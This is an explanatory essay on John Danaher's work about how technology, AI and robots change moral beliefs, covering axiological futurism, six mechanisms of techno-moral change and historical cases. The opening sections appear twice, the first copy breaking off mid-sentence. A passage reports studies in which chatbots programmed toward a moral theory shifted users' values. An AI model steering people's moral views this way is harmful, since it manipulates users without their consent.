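# John Danaher on how AI and robotics change morality

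## What does Danaher study, and why?

John Danaher is a philosopher and legal scholar who studies how technologies change what people believe to be good and right, and how they act on those beliefs. Danaher has taught in the School of Law at the University of Galway since 2014 and wrote *Automation and Utopia* (2019), a book about human flourishing in a world without work. The idea behind the research is that technologies help people get what they already want, but can also change, over time, what they want and which acts they praise or condemn. *How Technology Alters Morality and Why It Matters* (Danaher, 2024), a column for roboticists, uses privacy as the example. Some people argue that surveillance and convenient online services have made privacy nearly obsolete, while others think the same pressure makes it more precious than ever.

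Four papers make up most of this work. Danaher (2021), in *Axiological Futurism*, proposed a research programme on the values people may hold in the future. Danaher and Sætra (2022), in *Technology and moral change*, examined how AI and robotics are affecting truth and trust. Later that year, Danaher and Hopster (2022), in *The normative significance of future moral revolutions*, catalogued eight views of what future moral upheavals should mean for people now. In 2023, Danaher and Sætra added a taxonomy of six mechanisms by which technology changes morality. Danaher (2024) condenses much of this work in a short essay, *Why Values are Always Apt for Technological Disruption*, which explains which features of values let technology unsettle them.

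### Social and ideal morality

The word "morality" can mean what Danaher and Sætra call social morality, which is what people in a society believe to be good or bad, right or wrong, and how they act on those beliefs. It can also mean ideal morality, which is what is in fact good or right, whatever people believe. For example, most people once thought slavery permissible, and some thought it good, but most now think it wrong. Social morality has changed, but it does not follow that slavery used to be permissible. Nearly everyone who condemns it today would say that it was always wrong and that earlier generations failed to see this.

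Danaher studies social morality, so the research can stay neutral on whether moral truth ever changes. Even someone who believes in eternal moral truths has to admit that people's awareness of them has varied a good deal. People can also keep an abstract value and give it new content, as when they come to think that justice requires progressive taxation. In *Interview with John Danaher on axiological futurism* (Vilaça and Karasinski, 2023), Danaher added that a fixed principle such as "maximise wellbeing" gives little guidance until somebody works out what it means in a particular society with particular tools, and that new tools change what it means. Danaher thinks the research is incompatible with only one theory, an extreme subjectivism on which the moral rule is whatever an individual happens to believe.

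This neutrality limits what a study of social morality can show. Researchers can find that beliefs changed, and perhaps why, but not whether they changed for the better. Danaher allows in his 2024 essay that technology might push people closer to ideal values or further from them. Judging which has happened requires a view about ideal morality, so the judgment can't be neutral. *Axiological Futurism* concedes that researchers who want to recommend a direction have to engage with the argument about moral progress, though those who only describe value change can skip it.

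Danaher and Sætra count a change in behaviour as a change in morality only if it meets three conditions. It must be systematic, not accidental or temporary. It must occur across a sufficiently wide population. And people must commonly describe it in moral language, as good or bad, right or wrong, and respond to it with moral emotions such as pride, guilt or shame. These conditions exclude cases where people under pressure lie to their friends, defend the lie at the time and regret it later, because the morality of lying hasn't changed.

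Danaher and Sætra admit that the border remains fuzzy. They put no number on "sufficiently wide", and they note that social scientists still disagree about what separates a moral norm from a merely social one. The condition about language is also harder to apply when the moral change is that people stop moralising about something. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, gives the example of birth outside marriage, which the English condemned heavily until the early twentieth century and now hardly think of as a moral matter, so there is little moral talk about it today. The condition can handle such cases if it requires only a change in people's *use* of moral language, which is how Danaher and Sætra put it at one point. Nobody can apply the test directly to future changes, and they acknowledge that some of their own cases are speculative.

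### How a single value can vary

Danaher's 2024 essay defines a value as something desirable, worth pursuing or worth honouring. Values are plural, and each can vary along two dimensions.

One is internal, in that people can agree on a value but disagree about what it is. Freedom might mean that nobody interferes with you, that nobody has the power to, or that you live as your authentic self. A slave whose master never gives an order is free in the first sense but not in the second. When a society writes freedom into its constitution, a great deal depends on which conception it adopts, and a shift from one to another changes its values even if the word stays the same.

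The other dimension is external, and concerns how a value ranks against its neighbours. In a pandemic, people who all care about both freedom and public health can still quarrel over which should give way. To convey how much room this leaves, Danaher borrows a theory from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who holds that ten basic values recur across most cultures. Any of the ten could come first, any of the remaining nine second, and so on down, so the number of possible rankings is

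10! = 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800.

That figure assumes no ties and ignores differences in how each value is understood. If each value had just two rival conceptions, every ranking would come in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions and the total would pass 3.7 billion. Most of these are surely not ways that any society could live. But the calculation supports Danaher's point that people could agree completely on a list of basic values and still disagree about almost everything else.

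From this Danaher concludes that values never quite settle, and compares them to particles jiggling in a fluid. A technology may then need only to make one conception of a value easier to achieve, or one value harder to pursue than its rivals, for the arrangement to shift. I think "may" is the right word: 

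## What does Danaher study, and why?

John Danaher is a philosopher and legal scholar who studies how technologies change people's beliefs about what is good and right, and how people act on those beliefs. Danaher has taught in the School of Law at the University of Galway since 2014 and wrote *Automation and Utopia* (2019), a book about human flourishing in a world without work. The research is based on the idea that technology helps people get what they already want, but can also, over time, change what they want and which acts they praise or condemn. *How Technology Alters Morality and Why It Matters* (Danaher, 2024), a column for roboticists, uses privacy as its example. Some people argue that surveillance and convenient online services have made privacy nearly obsolete, while others think the same pressure makes it more precious than ever.

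Four papers make up most of this work. In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher (2021) proposed a research programme on the values people may hold in the future. In *Technology and moral change*, Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra (2022) examined how AI and robotics are affecting truth and trust. *The normative significance of future moral revolutions* (Danaher and Hopster, 2022) catalogued eight views of what future moral upheavals should mean for people now. Danaher and Sætra (2023) added a taxonomy of six mechanisms by which technology changes morality. A short essay, *Why Values are Always Apt for Technological Disruption* (Danaher, 2024), summarizes much of this work and explains which features of values let technology unsettle them.

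### Social and ideal morality

Danaher and Sætra use "social morality" to mean what people in a society believe to be good or bad, right or wrong, and how they act on those beliefs. Ideal morality is what is in fact good or right, whatever people believe. For example, most people once thought slavery permissible, and some thought it good, but most people now think it wrong. Social morality has changed, but it does not follow that slavery used to be all right. Nearly everyone who condemns it today would say that it was always wrong and that earlier generations failed to see this.

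Danaher studies social morality, so the research can stay neutral on whether moral truth ever changes. Even someone who believes in eternal moral truths has to admit that people's awareness of them has varied a good deal. People can also keep an abstract value and give it new content, as when they come to think that justice requires progressive taxation. In *Interview with John Danaher on axiological futurism* (Vilaça and Karasinski, 2023), Danaher added that a fixed principle such as "maximise wellbeing" gives little guidance until somebody works out what it means in a particular society with the tools that society has, and that new tools change the answer. Danaher thinks the research is incompatible with only one theory, an extreme subjectivism on which the moral rule is whatever the individual believes.

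A neutral study of social morality can show that beliefs changed, and perhaps why, but not whether they changed for the better. Danaher's 2024 essay allows that technology might move people closer to ideal values or further from them. Judging which has happened requires a view about ideal morality, which means giving up neutrality. Danaher concedes something close to this in *Axiological Futurism*, where he says that researchers who only describe value change can avoid the debate about moral progress, but those who want to recommend a direction may have to join it.

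Danaher and Sætra count a change in behaviour as a change in morality only if it meets three conditions. It must be systematic, not accidental or temporary. It must occur across a sufficiently wide population. And people must commonly describe it in moral language, as good or bad, right or wrong, and respond to it with moral emotions such as pride, guilt or shame. For example, when people lie to their friends under pressure, defend the lie at the time and regret it later, the morality of lying has not changed.

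Danaher and Sætra admit that the border remains fuzzy. They put no number on "sufficiently wide", and they note that social scientists still disagree about what separates a moral norm from a merely social one. The condition about language is also harder to apply when the moral change is that people have stopped moralising about something. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, gives the example of birth outside marriage, which the English condemned heavily until the early twentieth century and now hardly think of as a moral matter. Anyone looking for moral talk about it today would find little. The condition can cover such cases if it asks whether people's *use* of moral language has changed, which is how Danaher and Sætra put it at one point. Nobody can apply the test directly to future changes, and Danaher and Sætra say that some of their own cases are speculative.

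### How a single value can vary

Danaher's 2024 essay defines a value as something desirable, worth pursuing or worth honouring. Values are plural, and each can vary along two dimensions.

One is internal, since people can agree on a value but disagree about what it is. Freedom might mean that nobody interferes with you, that nobody has the power to interfere with you, or that you live as your authentic self. A slave whose master never gives an order is free in the first sense but not the second. When a society writes freedom into its constitution, a great deal depends on which conception prevails, and a shift from one to another is a change of values even if the word stays the same.

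The other dimension is external, and concerns how a value ranks against its neighbours. In a pandemic, people who all care about both freedom and public health can still quarrel over which should give way. To convey how much room this leaves, Danaher borrows a theory from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who holds that most cultures share ten basic values. Any of the ten could come first, any of the remaining nine second, and so on down, so the number of possible rankings is

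10! = 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800.

That figure assumes no ties and leaves out different conceptions of the same value. If each value had just two rival conceptions, every ranking would come in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions and the total would pass 3.7 billion. Surely no society could live by most of these. Still, the calculation shows, as Danaher intends, that people could agree completely on a list of basic values and have plenty left to argue about.

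Danaher concludes from this that values never quite settle, and he compares them to particles jiggling in a fluid. A technology may then be able to shift values just by making one conception of a value easier to achieve, or one value harder to pursue than its rivals. This argument is more convincing about how values could shift than about how often they do. A value with many rivals might keep its place for centuries, and as Hopster points out, nobody has a good theory of when a long-stable value will remain stable.

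### Axiological futurism

Danaher uses the term "axiological futurism" for the systematic study of the values people may hold in the future (an axiology is an account of what is good and bad). The case for it is partly prudential, because values have changed before and will probably change again, and people's decisions now will have effects that last into that future. Danaher and Sætra compare value change to the other long-run effects that planners consider before building a road through open countryside. Studying future values could show how to improve today's values if they are mistaken, or help their defenders anticipate threats if they are correct.

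Danaher also criticises other research on the future. People study climate change or superintelligent AI because they value certain things and fear losing them, yet they often assume that technology will change enormously while values stay roughly the same. In the interview, Danaher says the same assumption underlies European technology policy, which treats dignity, freedom and equality as fixed standards for judging new inventions, and admits to having worked that way too. The criticism is weaker against research on human extinction, which would leave nobody to hold new values, than against plans for a society that continues. It doesn't favour optimism either, since a survey of possible values might reveal more or fewer good futures than people had supposed.

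The method starts from the parts of a value system:

- a list of goods and bads;
- a view of who counts morally;
- a ranking of these goods and beings, including which goods have intrinsic value (people value them for their own sake) and which have only instrumental value (people value them for what they bring about);
- an attitude to take towards what is valuable, such as maximising it or protecting it.

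Danaher calls the set of all possible combinations "axiological possibility space". A society moves through this space when it adds or drops a good or a bad, widens or narrows the circle of beings that count morally, or re-ranks its existing values. For instance, as religion lost influence in industrial societies, many people stopped seeing premarital sex as bad, while fascism narrowed the circle of beings that count. Danaher puts values before duties because he thinks people must know who can be harmed before they can work out what they owe them. Followers of Kant would reverse the order, and Danaher leaves that dispute open.

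A society's morality changes partly because of ideas and partly because of material conditions, and Danaher expects each to influence the other. For example, slavery was legally abolished after the industrial revolution had begun, when machines had removed some of the need for slave labour. But mechanised cotton mills also raised demand for cotton picked by slaves, which weakens the example.

Danaher suggests exploring the space by mapping the logical options for a value, such as high or low equality of opportunity against high or low equality of outcome. He would draw evidence about causes from history, comparisons between cultures and experiments. In one such experiment, the Moral Machine, MIT researchers asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash. It found cultural differences in how people rank moral subjects, but covered only one technology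 and one kind of dilemma. Danaher also wants people from several disciplines to work together in groups, because lone authors tend to fix on a single technology and a single consequence. The groups would first generate ideas, then criticise them, then agree on a shared output.

Danaher answers the worry that forecasts of this kind are usually wrong by saying that the aim is to plan for a range of scenarios, not to predict one. Danaher also argues that people can see past their own morality, much as historians can work out what it was like to believe that the sun circles the earth without believing it themselves. Danaher grants that pictures of the future can be self-fulfilling, but thinks this affects all research on the future. For example, people who like the idea of a world without privacy can use it to argue for one.

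The worked example in *Axiological Futurism* builds on the historian Ian Morris's argument that the way a society captures energy, by foraging, farming or burning fossil fuels, shapes its views on equality and violence. Capturing energy takes intelligence, meaning the ability to solve problems in different environments, so Danaher suggests that the kind of intelligence a society relies on may shape its values. He places real societies somewhere inside a triangle, with a different kind of society at each corner. One relies on individual intelligence and prizes self-determination and responsibility. Another relies on collective intelligence and prizes solidarity and the common good. The third relies on machines to solve its important problems and values leisure, play and abundance.

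It is hard to know how much weight to give this model. In the interview, Danaher places China nearer the AI corner and the European Union nearer the individual corner, while calling the comparison very simplistic. But the Chinese example is the use of AI for social control, which fits the collective corner's cohesion at least as well as the AI corner's life of leisure. The model is also one author's speculation about one driver of change, which the paper warns against. Danaher acknowledges most of these problems. The paper calls the model overly simplistic, and in the interview Danaher doubts that it is correct and denies that it is central to the proposal.

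### Has Danaher answered the critics?

Danaher's example of a value system not worth studying is one in which the only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. Countless such systems are possible in some minimal sense, and Hopster objects that Danaher has no worked-out test for separating the possibilities that matter from the rest. Under Hopster's own test, a future value change is realistic if nothing we know rules it out and we also have some positive reason to take it seriously, such as a well-understood mechanism that could produce it or a historical precedent. The knee-scratching system fails this test because we have no positive reason to take it seriously.

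Hopster also thinks that Danaher relies too heavily on the goods that philosophers already recognise. Sustainability became a widely shared value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, and an older list would have missed it. The criticism is a little unfair, since Danaher's list ends with "and so on" and the addition of new goods is one of the changes the method is meant to find. The example also counts against Hopster's own test, which might well have rejected sustainability in 1900, when it had no obvious precedent and few people could have described the mechanism that would produce it. Hopster's best remedy is to ask what problems societies are going to face, because moral norms often develop in response to problems.

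When the aim is to guide decisions, Hopster would narrow the search further and start with the value changes that would do the most harm. Hopster's model is climate research, where a collapse of the Gulf Stream can deserve attention even if it is very unlikely, because it is realistic and the damage would be severe.

Danaher has answered Hopster only in part. In the interview, he agreed that the space is too vast to describe and said that researchers must bring in constraints, such as constitutions. Irish voters can amend theirs by a simple majority, while the American one is very hard to change, so some value changes are less open to the United States. But this only rules possibilities out, and Hopster wants a positive reason for including them. Values can also change without constitutional change, as American attitudes to same-sex marriage did to a great extent. In his 2024 essay, Danaher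 argues instead that the plurality of values matters, not the limits of the space. That is enough to show that technology can disrupt values, but it doesn't help a planner choose five scenarios from several million.

The other published criticism is *Two notes on Axiological Futurism*, a four-page commentary by the philosopher Björn Lundgren (2023), which argues for redefining the agenda to focus on disagreement and on comparing value systems. Danaher commented on it before publication, but the University of Galway's list of Danaher's publications, which runs to 2025, includes no reply. The 2024 essay moves closer to Lundgren's position, without mentioning the commentary, by arguing that values are so easy to disrupt because people dispute their meaning and rank. The 2021 method already included comparison, but mainly as evidence about what is possible and what causes change. Making disagreement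 the subject would change what researchers look for. A country that has become evenly split over privacy may not meet Danaher and Sætra's conditions for a change in social morality, yet the split could be the most important thing to know about it. Hopster suggests disagreement as a possible early sign of moral change, but says there is not yet a theory for telling when it is a reliable one.

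## How does technology change moral beliefs and practices?

Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology, argues that using a tool changes how a person acts and what they notice, so the tool is never just a neutral link between the person and the world. Philosophers call this technological mediation. Pragmatic mediation changes what people can do and what they must give up to do it, while hermeneutic mediation changes how they interpret what they see. Danaher and Sætra used this distinction in their 2022 paper on truth and trust. Their *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023) splits the pragmatic changes into two mechanisms, keeps interpretation as a third, and adds three ways in which technology changes relationships, for a total of six. Danaher and Sætra, like Verbeek, treat technology as one of several causes of moral change, alongside ideology, institutions and material limits.

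### The six mechanisms

Technology can change moral beliefs and practices by giving people new options. Mechanical ventilators, developed in the early 1950s, could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working. Doctors then had to decide whether they could switch the machine off and whether surgeons could take the patient's organs, which nobody had needed to ask before. Most ethicists eventually accepted organ donation in such cases, preferably with prior consent, and medicine adopted a new definition of death, brain death. New options can also remove excuses. People who had only a landline could not answer calls away from home, but someone who ignores a mobile phone may have to explain why.

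Technology can also make an existing option easier or harder to choose by changing the money, effort or risk involved, including the risk of punishment. Contraception, discussed next, is the main example. These changes affect morality because many moral rules depend on unpleasant consequences for breaking them. Anonymous comment sections let people be rude with almost no consequences. Camera phones have made breaking the rules riskier for a girl in a strict religious community, who might once have done so in private among friends but now has to worry that someone will film her.

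Technology can give people new partners for relationships, such as people on other continents or, more controversially, robots. People then have to work out what these relationships are worth and what each side owes the other, and they may extend old rules or invent new ones. The answers are unsettled for robots, and even Danaher and Sætra, who wrote the taxonomy together, disagree. Danaher has defended the possibility of friendship with robots, while Sætra thinks that love for a robot would be deficient because it would rest on power, convenience and control instead of mutual respect.

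Technology can change what people in an existing relationship expect of each other by changing what they can do for each other. Email and smartphones made it possible to answer a colleague at any hour. Colleagues began to expect prompt answers and to criticise people who didn't give them, so answering promptly became something like a duty. In a backlash against this, some workers now write under their emails that they expect no reply outside office hours, and some countries restrict out-of-hours email by law.

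The balance of power matters too, because the stronger side of a relationship usually gets more from it and demands more. The sociologist Stephen Barley studied American car dealerships. Before about 2000, customers knew little about the cars, could not easily compare prices and found it hard to walk out of a negotiation. Salespeople often lied to ingratiate themselves and faked urgency. Once customers could compare prices online and end a negotiation by hanging up the phone, salespeople bargained more honestly. Their practice clearly changed, but it is less clear that anyone's beliefs about lying did, since customers had presumably disliked it all along.

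The sixth mechanism is a change in perception, and Verbeek's best-known example is obstetric ultrasound. The scan shows the foetus as a separate being, and measurements such as the fold at the nape of its neck present it as a possible patient. Where abortion is available, parents who would once have just been expecting a child now have a choice about whether to continue the pregnancy. Their interpretation of the scan depends on what they already believed. People who thought the foetus deserved protection will probably become more certain, while others may see a patient whose suffering they can prevent, even by ending the pregnancy.

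### Contraception, step by step

According to economic research that Danaher and Sætra cite, the risk of pregnancy is more than 85% a year without contraception and less than 5% with effective contraception. If the risk stayed the same every year, a woman would be almost certain to become pregnant within five years without contraception (1 − 0.15⁵ ≈ 99.99%), and would have at most a 23% chance with it (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%).

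The taboo on premarital sex rested partly on this risk. When the risk fell, more unmarried people had sex, for the same reasons as before, such as pleasure and intimacy. As the behaviour spread, it came to seem less shameful. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys in which 29% of Americans judged premarital sex "not wrong at all" in the early 1970s and 55% did by the 2010s.

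The stigma of birth outside marriage then weakened too, even though contraception prevents births. The economist Marina Adshade attributes this to people who took advantage of the new norm about sex but used no contraception, or whose contraception failed. Some of them had children outside marriage, and as this became more common, it became more acceptable. Danaher and Sætra call this a second-order effect, meaning that a technology's moral effect in one domain leads to a moral change in another.

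Failed contraception probably explains little of this. If the risk of pregnancy fell from 85% to 5%, the number of unmarried people having sex would have to rise seventeenfold before births returned to their old level. The true multiple is smaller because couples already had cruder ways of avoiding pregnancy. Even so, most of the effect likely came from people who followed the new norm without using contraception.

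There are also reasons to doubt that contraception started the process by itself. Scholars also credit rising individualism and women's growing participation in the workforce. Some date a first sexual revolution to the 1920s, decades before American regulators approved the pill in 1960, though they give contraception a large role in that one too. Moral aims also influenced the technology. The birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger's organisation helped to fund the research behind the pill, and her movement wanted women to be free to enjoy sex without risking pregnancy. Hopster and colleagues therefore call contraception an enabling technology. They think the change would have been hard to bring about without it, but they don't claim it was enough on its own.

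### Levels, layers and interactions

One technology can have different moral effects on individuals, groups and societies. If sex robots became common, some individuals would find something like love and others would not. Some groups might gain more than others. If many people came to prefer the robots, governments would have to rethink family policy.

The mechanisms can also operate together, and a smartphone involves all six. It lets its owner film a concert and makes it easier to keep in touch. It brings distant people within reach, and those people then expect quick replies. It lets citizens record the police. It also changes perception by encouraging people to see their experiences as material to share or sell.

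Technologies also interact. Cars made drunk driving possible, and the alcohol interlock, which stops a drunk driver from starting the engine, takes that option away. The internet, phone cameras, social media and machine learning all put pressure on privacy. Such interactions make it hard to tell how much each technology contributed if, for example, people come to care less about privacy.

### What history shows about causes

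Hopster and colleagues instead start with large moral changes and look for the part technology played in them. Besides the pill, they examine duelling, meat and the plough.

British gentlemen once fought duels to defend their honour, but the practice had died out by the mid-nineteenth century. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that duelling lost its point partly because businessmen and tradesmen took it up. Hopster and colleagues add that pistols made it possible for them to do so. Sword fighting took training that aristocrats received in their youth, whereas a middle-class man could get a pistol and use it with much less practice.

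Robert Shoemaker, the historian who supplies most of their facts about weapons, rejects the part of this story about the middle class. In his London data for 1660–1724 and 1775–1800, the vast majority of duellists in both periods were gentlemen, although the share of other men rose. He thinks duelling declined because gentlemen came to prize gentleness and self-control, and because lawsuits and newspaper statements offered better ways to defend a reputation. If he is right, pistols did little to end duelling, though they changed how men fought duels.

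The moral conflict over meat is unresolved. Concern for animals has grown since the 1960s, but so has meat production in Europe and North America. Technology has contributed to both, since antibiotics and vaccines made factory farming possible and activists use hidden cameras to expose it. Hopster and colleagues suggest that tasty, affordable substitutes, including meat grown from cells, would make people more willing to give up factory farming. Their reasoning comes from the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who argues that opponents of slavery succeeded partly because they could point to wage labour as a workable alternative. This forecast can't show that technology has already changed anyone's morals, but it could be proved wrong, which makes it more useful than most claims in this literature.

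The best evidence that technology changes moral beliefs and practices comes from the plough. Ploughing takes upper-body strength and is hard to combine with childcare, so in societies that farmed with ploughs, men mostly worked the fields and women mostly worked at home. The economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn found that these societies have less equal gender norms today than societies that farmed with hoes and digging sticks, and that fewer women in them have jobs, own firms or sit in parliament. The pattern held when they controlled for income, religion, family structure and many other factors.

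They also compared places by how well the land suited the plough. Gender norms don't affect how suitable the land is, so if suitable land predicts unequal norms, the plough is more likely to be the cause, provided the land did not affect norms in some other way. The effect is robust but small. Nobody knows what gender norms were like before the plough, so the study shows that societies diverged, but not that any went through a moral revolution.

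Hopster and colleagues chose cases in which technology already seemed to matter, and they say they are not trying to discover new historical causes. Their cases can show how technology might change morality, but not how often it does so or how much it contributes compared with activism, law or religion.

### Concepts and uncertainty

In *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025) reply to Danaher and Sætra that when technology creates a new option, people rely heavily on moral concepts to decide what they should do with it. Ventilators could preserve the organs of a patient whose brain had stopped working, but doctors could justify taking those organs only once the concept of brain death let them count the patient as dead. They could then do so without breaking the rule that taking organs must not kill the donor. Similarly, after in vitro fertilisation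 gave more people a way to have children, its defenders used the concept of reproductive autonomy to claim a right to it.

Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink call concepts "second-order mediators" because technology first changes people's decisions, relationships or perceptions, and concepts then affect which rights and duties people think follow from the change. (Danaher and Sætra use "second-order" differently, to describe spillover.) Concepts can also keep morality from changing. People who still think that only humans can have moral rights may adopt robots without revising their views about who has rights.

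The reply sets out three versions of the idea that concepts mediate moral change. On the weak version, they often do; on the moderate version, they always do; and on the strong version, moral change always requires a new or altered concept. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink find the moderate version plausible, but it is close to being true by definition, because on this version a change in behaviour alone is not a moral change. The weak version is more useful, since researchers could find cases where it fails.

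Ventilators unsettled the concept of death, and a transplant technique now challenges the older concept, based on circulation. Under that concept, doctors can declare death when a patient's circulation has stopped irreversibly. Surgeons now sometimes restore circulation to part of the donor's body afterwards, to keep the organs in better condition, and clamp the vessels that lead to the brain. According to *The Moral Life of Organs in an Age of Technological Innovation* (2026), a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, this has renewed the debate about how to determine death.

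Some moral changes happen quietly, while others cause years of distress and argument. Neither mechanisms nor concepts explain this difference. In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) propose that technology disrupts morality when it leaves people unsure which values apply, or how to apply them. For example, ventilator patients with no brain activity were "dead" by one standard and "alive" by another, as Halsband (2025) puts it in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*. In 1957 anaesthesiologists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance, and he left it to doctors to define death. Two American newspapers then drew opposite conclusions from his statement. On Nickel et al.'s account, people facing this uncertainty search together for new concepts and rules, and the disruption eases if they find some that others accept.

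Uncertainty affects some people more than others, which Nickel and colleagues call "differential disruption". Home pregnancy tests, introduced in the late 1970s, pleased many couples, who could now learn the result before their doctor did. Doctors worried that women would misread the tests, and in 1976 one practitioner called for legislation to limit such "potentially dangerous kits". Women who bought the tests also risked gossip, so some travelled to other towns to get them.

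This describes well what disruption is like for the people involved, but it explains disruption less well. Nickel and colleagues understand disruption as the attempt to close a gap in people's concepts, so their idea of disruption already includes uncertainty. All three of their cases (the pregnancy test, the pill and brain death) are disruptive, so they have no case of moral change without disruption for comparison. Disruption may not always need shared uncertainty either, since they concede that social media seem to disrupt morality differently, by dividing people into groups that clash without inquiring together.

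### Does the taxonomy predict anything?

Danaher and Sætra aim to explain the mechanisms. They do not claim that their list is complete or that any one mechanism matters most. The list helps explain past changes because it makes people spell out steps they can check separately. For contraception, a historian can check whether the risk of pregnancy fell before behaviour changed, and whether behaviour changed before attitudes did. The mechanisms overlap. Danaher and Sætra describe changed expectations as a special case of changed options and costs, and note that every mechanism requires some change in perception.

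The taxonomy is much less useful for prediction, because the same mechanism can produce opposite results. Washing machines may have freed women to take jobs, or, as some sociologists argue, they may have raised standards of cleanliness and kept women at home doing more laundry. Danaher and Sætra don't choose between these accounts, since expectations within the household changed either way. But anyone trying to predict the effects of household robots would want to know which result to expect, and that depends on what people already value, who has power over whom, and which burdens keep the current norm in place. The taxonomy includes these factors but provides no way to weigh them.

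Danaher and Sætra's taxonomy may be most useful as a source of hypotheses. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), a proposal for experiments on technologies that don't exist yet, recommends using it to design scenarios so that researchers know which mechanism they are testing. Few recent experiments were designed to test the taxonomy, but several are relevant to it.

Technology may change moral practices by making it less uncomfortable to act unethically. In *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), a team led by Nils Köbis and Zoe Rahwan had people instruct machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. People asked for more cheating when they could set a broad goal or train the machine on examples instead of telling it what to do. PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* reports that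 the study built on the idea that people often avoid unethical acts because of the moral discomfort they cause. A vague instruction seems to reduce that discomfort. The experiment measured only what people did, so it doesn't show whether they came to see cheating as more acceptable.

In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025) asked 432 American adults to imagine the world in ten years and say how the two parties should behave in seven types of relationship, such as close friends or teacher and student. Some participants read about two humans, and others about a human and a superintelligent AI. People often resisted applying norms of care and romance to relationships with an AI. They also wanted humans to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every role, even when the human was the student and the AI was the teacher. So people don't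 simply apply the same norms when an AI takes over a human role. But the participants were imagining the future, and people who have lived with an AI companion for years might answer differently.

In a companion paper, *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025) propose a test in which researchers would measure one group's norms for human–AI relationships and use them to predict how a second group judges particular acts, such as an AI companion teasing a user who is sad. Earlier work found that this method predicts moral judgments about human relationships better than genetic relatedness or social closeness does. To detect moral change, researchers would also have to repeat the measurements as AI companions become more common.

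The perception mechanism also has some experimental support. Sætra suggested that people who spend time around robots may come to see humans as robot-like, which he calls "robotomorphy". Kim and McGill's *AI-induced dehumanization* (2025) reports a similar effect from five main experiments, in which participants encountered robots or chatbots with either high or low social and emotional abilities. Participants attributed a more humanlike mind to the more capable machines, and seeing more humanness in machines led them to see less of it in other people, which affected how they treated human employees. Whether this effect lasts outside the laboratory or becomes normal across a society is a separate question.

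The most direct experiments are on chatbots that discuss morality. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) followed 124 people for three weeks. They first responded to moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed 20 dilemmas with a chatbot programmed to favour either moral duties or the best overall consequences. The researchers measured their moral leanings then and again two weeks later, and concluded that such chatbots change people's morality. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*.

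None of the six mechanisms fits the chatbot very well, because it gives people moral arguments rather than a new option or an old one that is easier to choose. Danaher and Sætra could count these arguments as new information, but ultrasound and car-price websites don't come with a moral theory that somebody chose in advance. A chatbot's developer can pick the direction of the moral change, so it may be easier to predict than in any of their other examples.

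## How might AI and robots change truth, trust and equality?

A technology can weaken a value without convincing anyone that the value is worthless. In their 2022 paper on truth and trust, Danaher and Sætra assume that people value many things but have limited time, attention and resources, so pursuing one value leaves less for the others. If a technology makes truth harder to find, people may give up some truth for something easier to get. When enough people do this systematically, Danaher and Sætra count it as a change in social morality, even if everyone would still say that truth is good. This standard is looser than their own three conditions for moral change because it leaves out the one about moral language.

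### Truth

People value truth partly because it is useful, since someone who knows it is raining will take an umbrella. Many philosophers think true beliefs are also good in themselves. But nobody would spend a week counting the blades of grass on a lawn just to know the number, and some research suggests that people who are unrealistically optimistic about their health or circumstances do better on certain measures of well-being. Psychologists have also found that people tend to seek information that confirms what they already believe. Danaher and Sætra conclude that most people's commitment to truth is fickle even without the influence of technology.

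On their account, a group values truth if its members are committed to acquiring true beliefs and agree on a way to check them. Digital technology can interfere with both. Networks now carry more information than anyone can check, and deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video made with AI) can pass those checks. Online platforms compete for attention, so they promote whatever holds it, true or not, and people can easily avoid anyone who disagrees with them. Virtual reality might eventually let people move to a computer-generated world where unwelcome facts don't hold.

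As a result, truth becomes harder to find and falsehoods become easier to live with. Danaher and Sætra expect many people to settle for feeling good, expressing themselves or staying loyal to their group. The values that support truth might survive but serve a different purpose. For example, people might defend free speech because it helps them form an identity, and might demand accountability from those who break with the group instead of those who lie.

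Some people may instead value truth more because it is scarce. Danaher and Sætra's examples are online communities of rationalists and Julia Galef's book *The Scout Mindset* (2021), which urges readers to resist motivated reasoning. People who still care about truth may also need specialists to find it for them, such as auditors who can recognise deepfakes, and those specialists would gain power.

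Danaher and Sætra say that digital technology weakens the instrumental value of truth, but much of their argument shows only that truth has become harder to find. A patient choosing a cancer treatment is still better off with true beliefs about it, and being able to spot true claims is an even bigger advantage when false ones are everywhere. The argument works better for beliefs that do the believer little harm when they are wrong, which probably includes most people's opinions about national politics. Galef's book is also weak evidence that scarcity has led people to value truth more for its own sake, because by Danaher and Sætra's own account she argues that truth is still very useful.

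### Trust and reliance

Trusting someone partly means expecting them to do what you hope. Danaher and Sætra distinguish two reasons for expecting this, following the researchers Emma Levine and Maurice Schweitzer. You might trust a friend's benevolence, meaning you think she wishes you well, or her integrity, meaning you think she sticks to principles such as honesty. Levine and Schweitzer found that a well-meant lie tends to increase trust in the liar's benevolence but reduce trust in their integrity. Reliance requires neither belief, so you can rely on a dishwasher without thinking it kind or honest.

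Trust is useful because it lets people cooperate without checking everything. It is also valuable in itself, because trusting someone shows respect for their honesty, their competence and their standing as an equal. If people replaced trust with reliance, they might keep most of the practical benefits but lose this way of showing respect.

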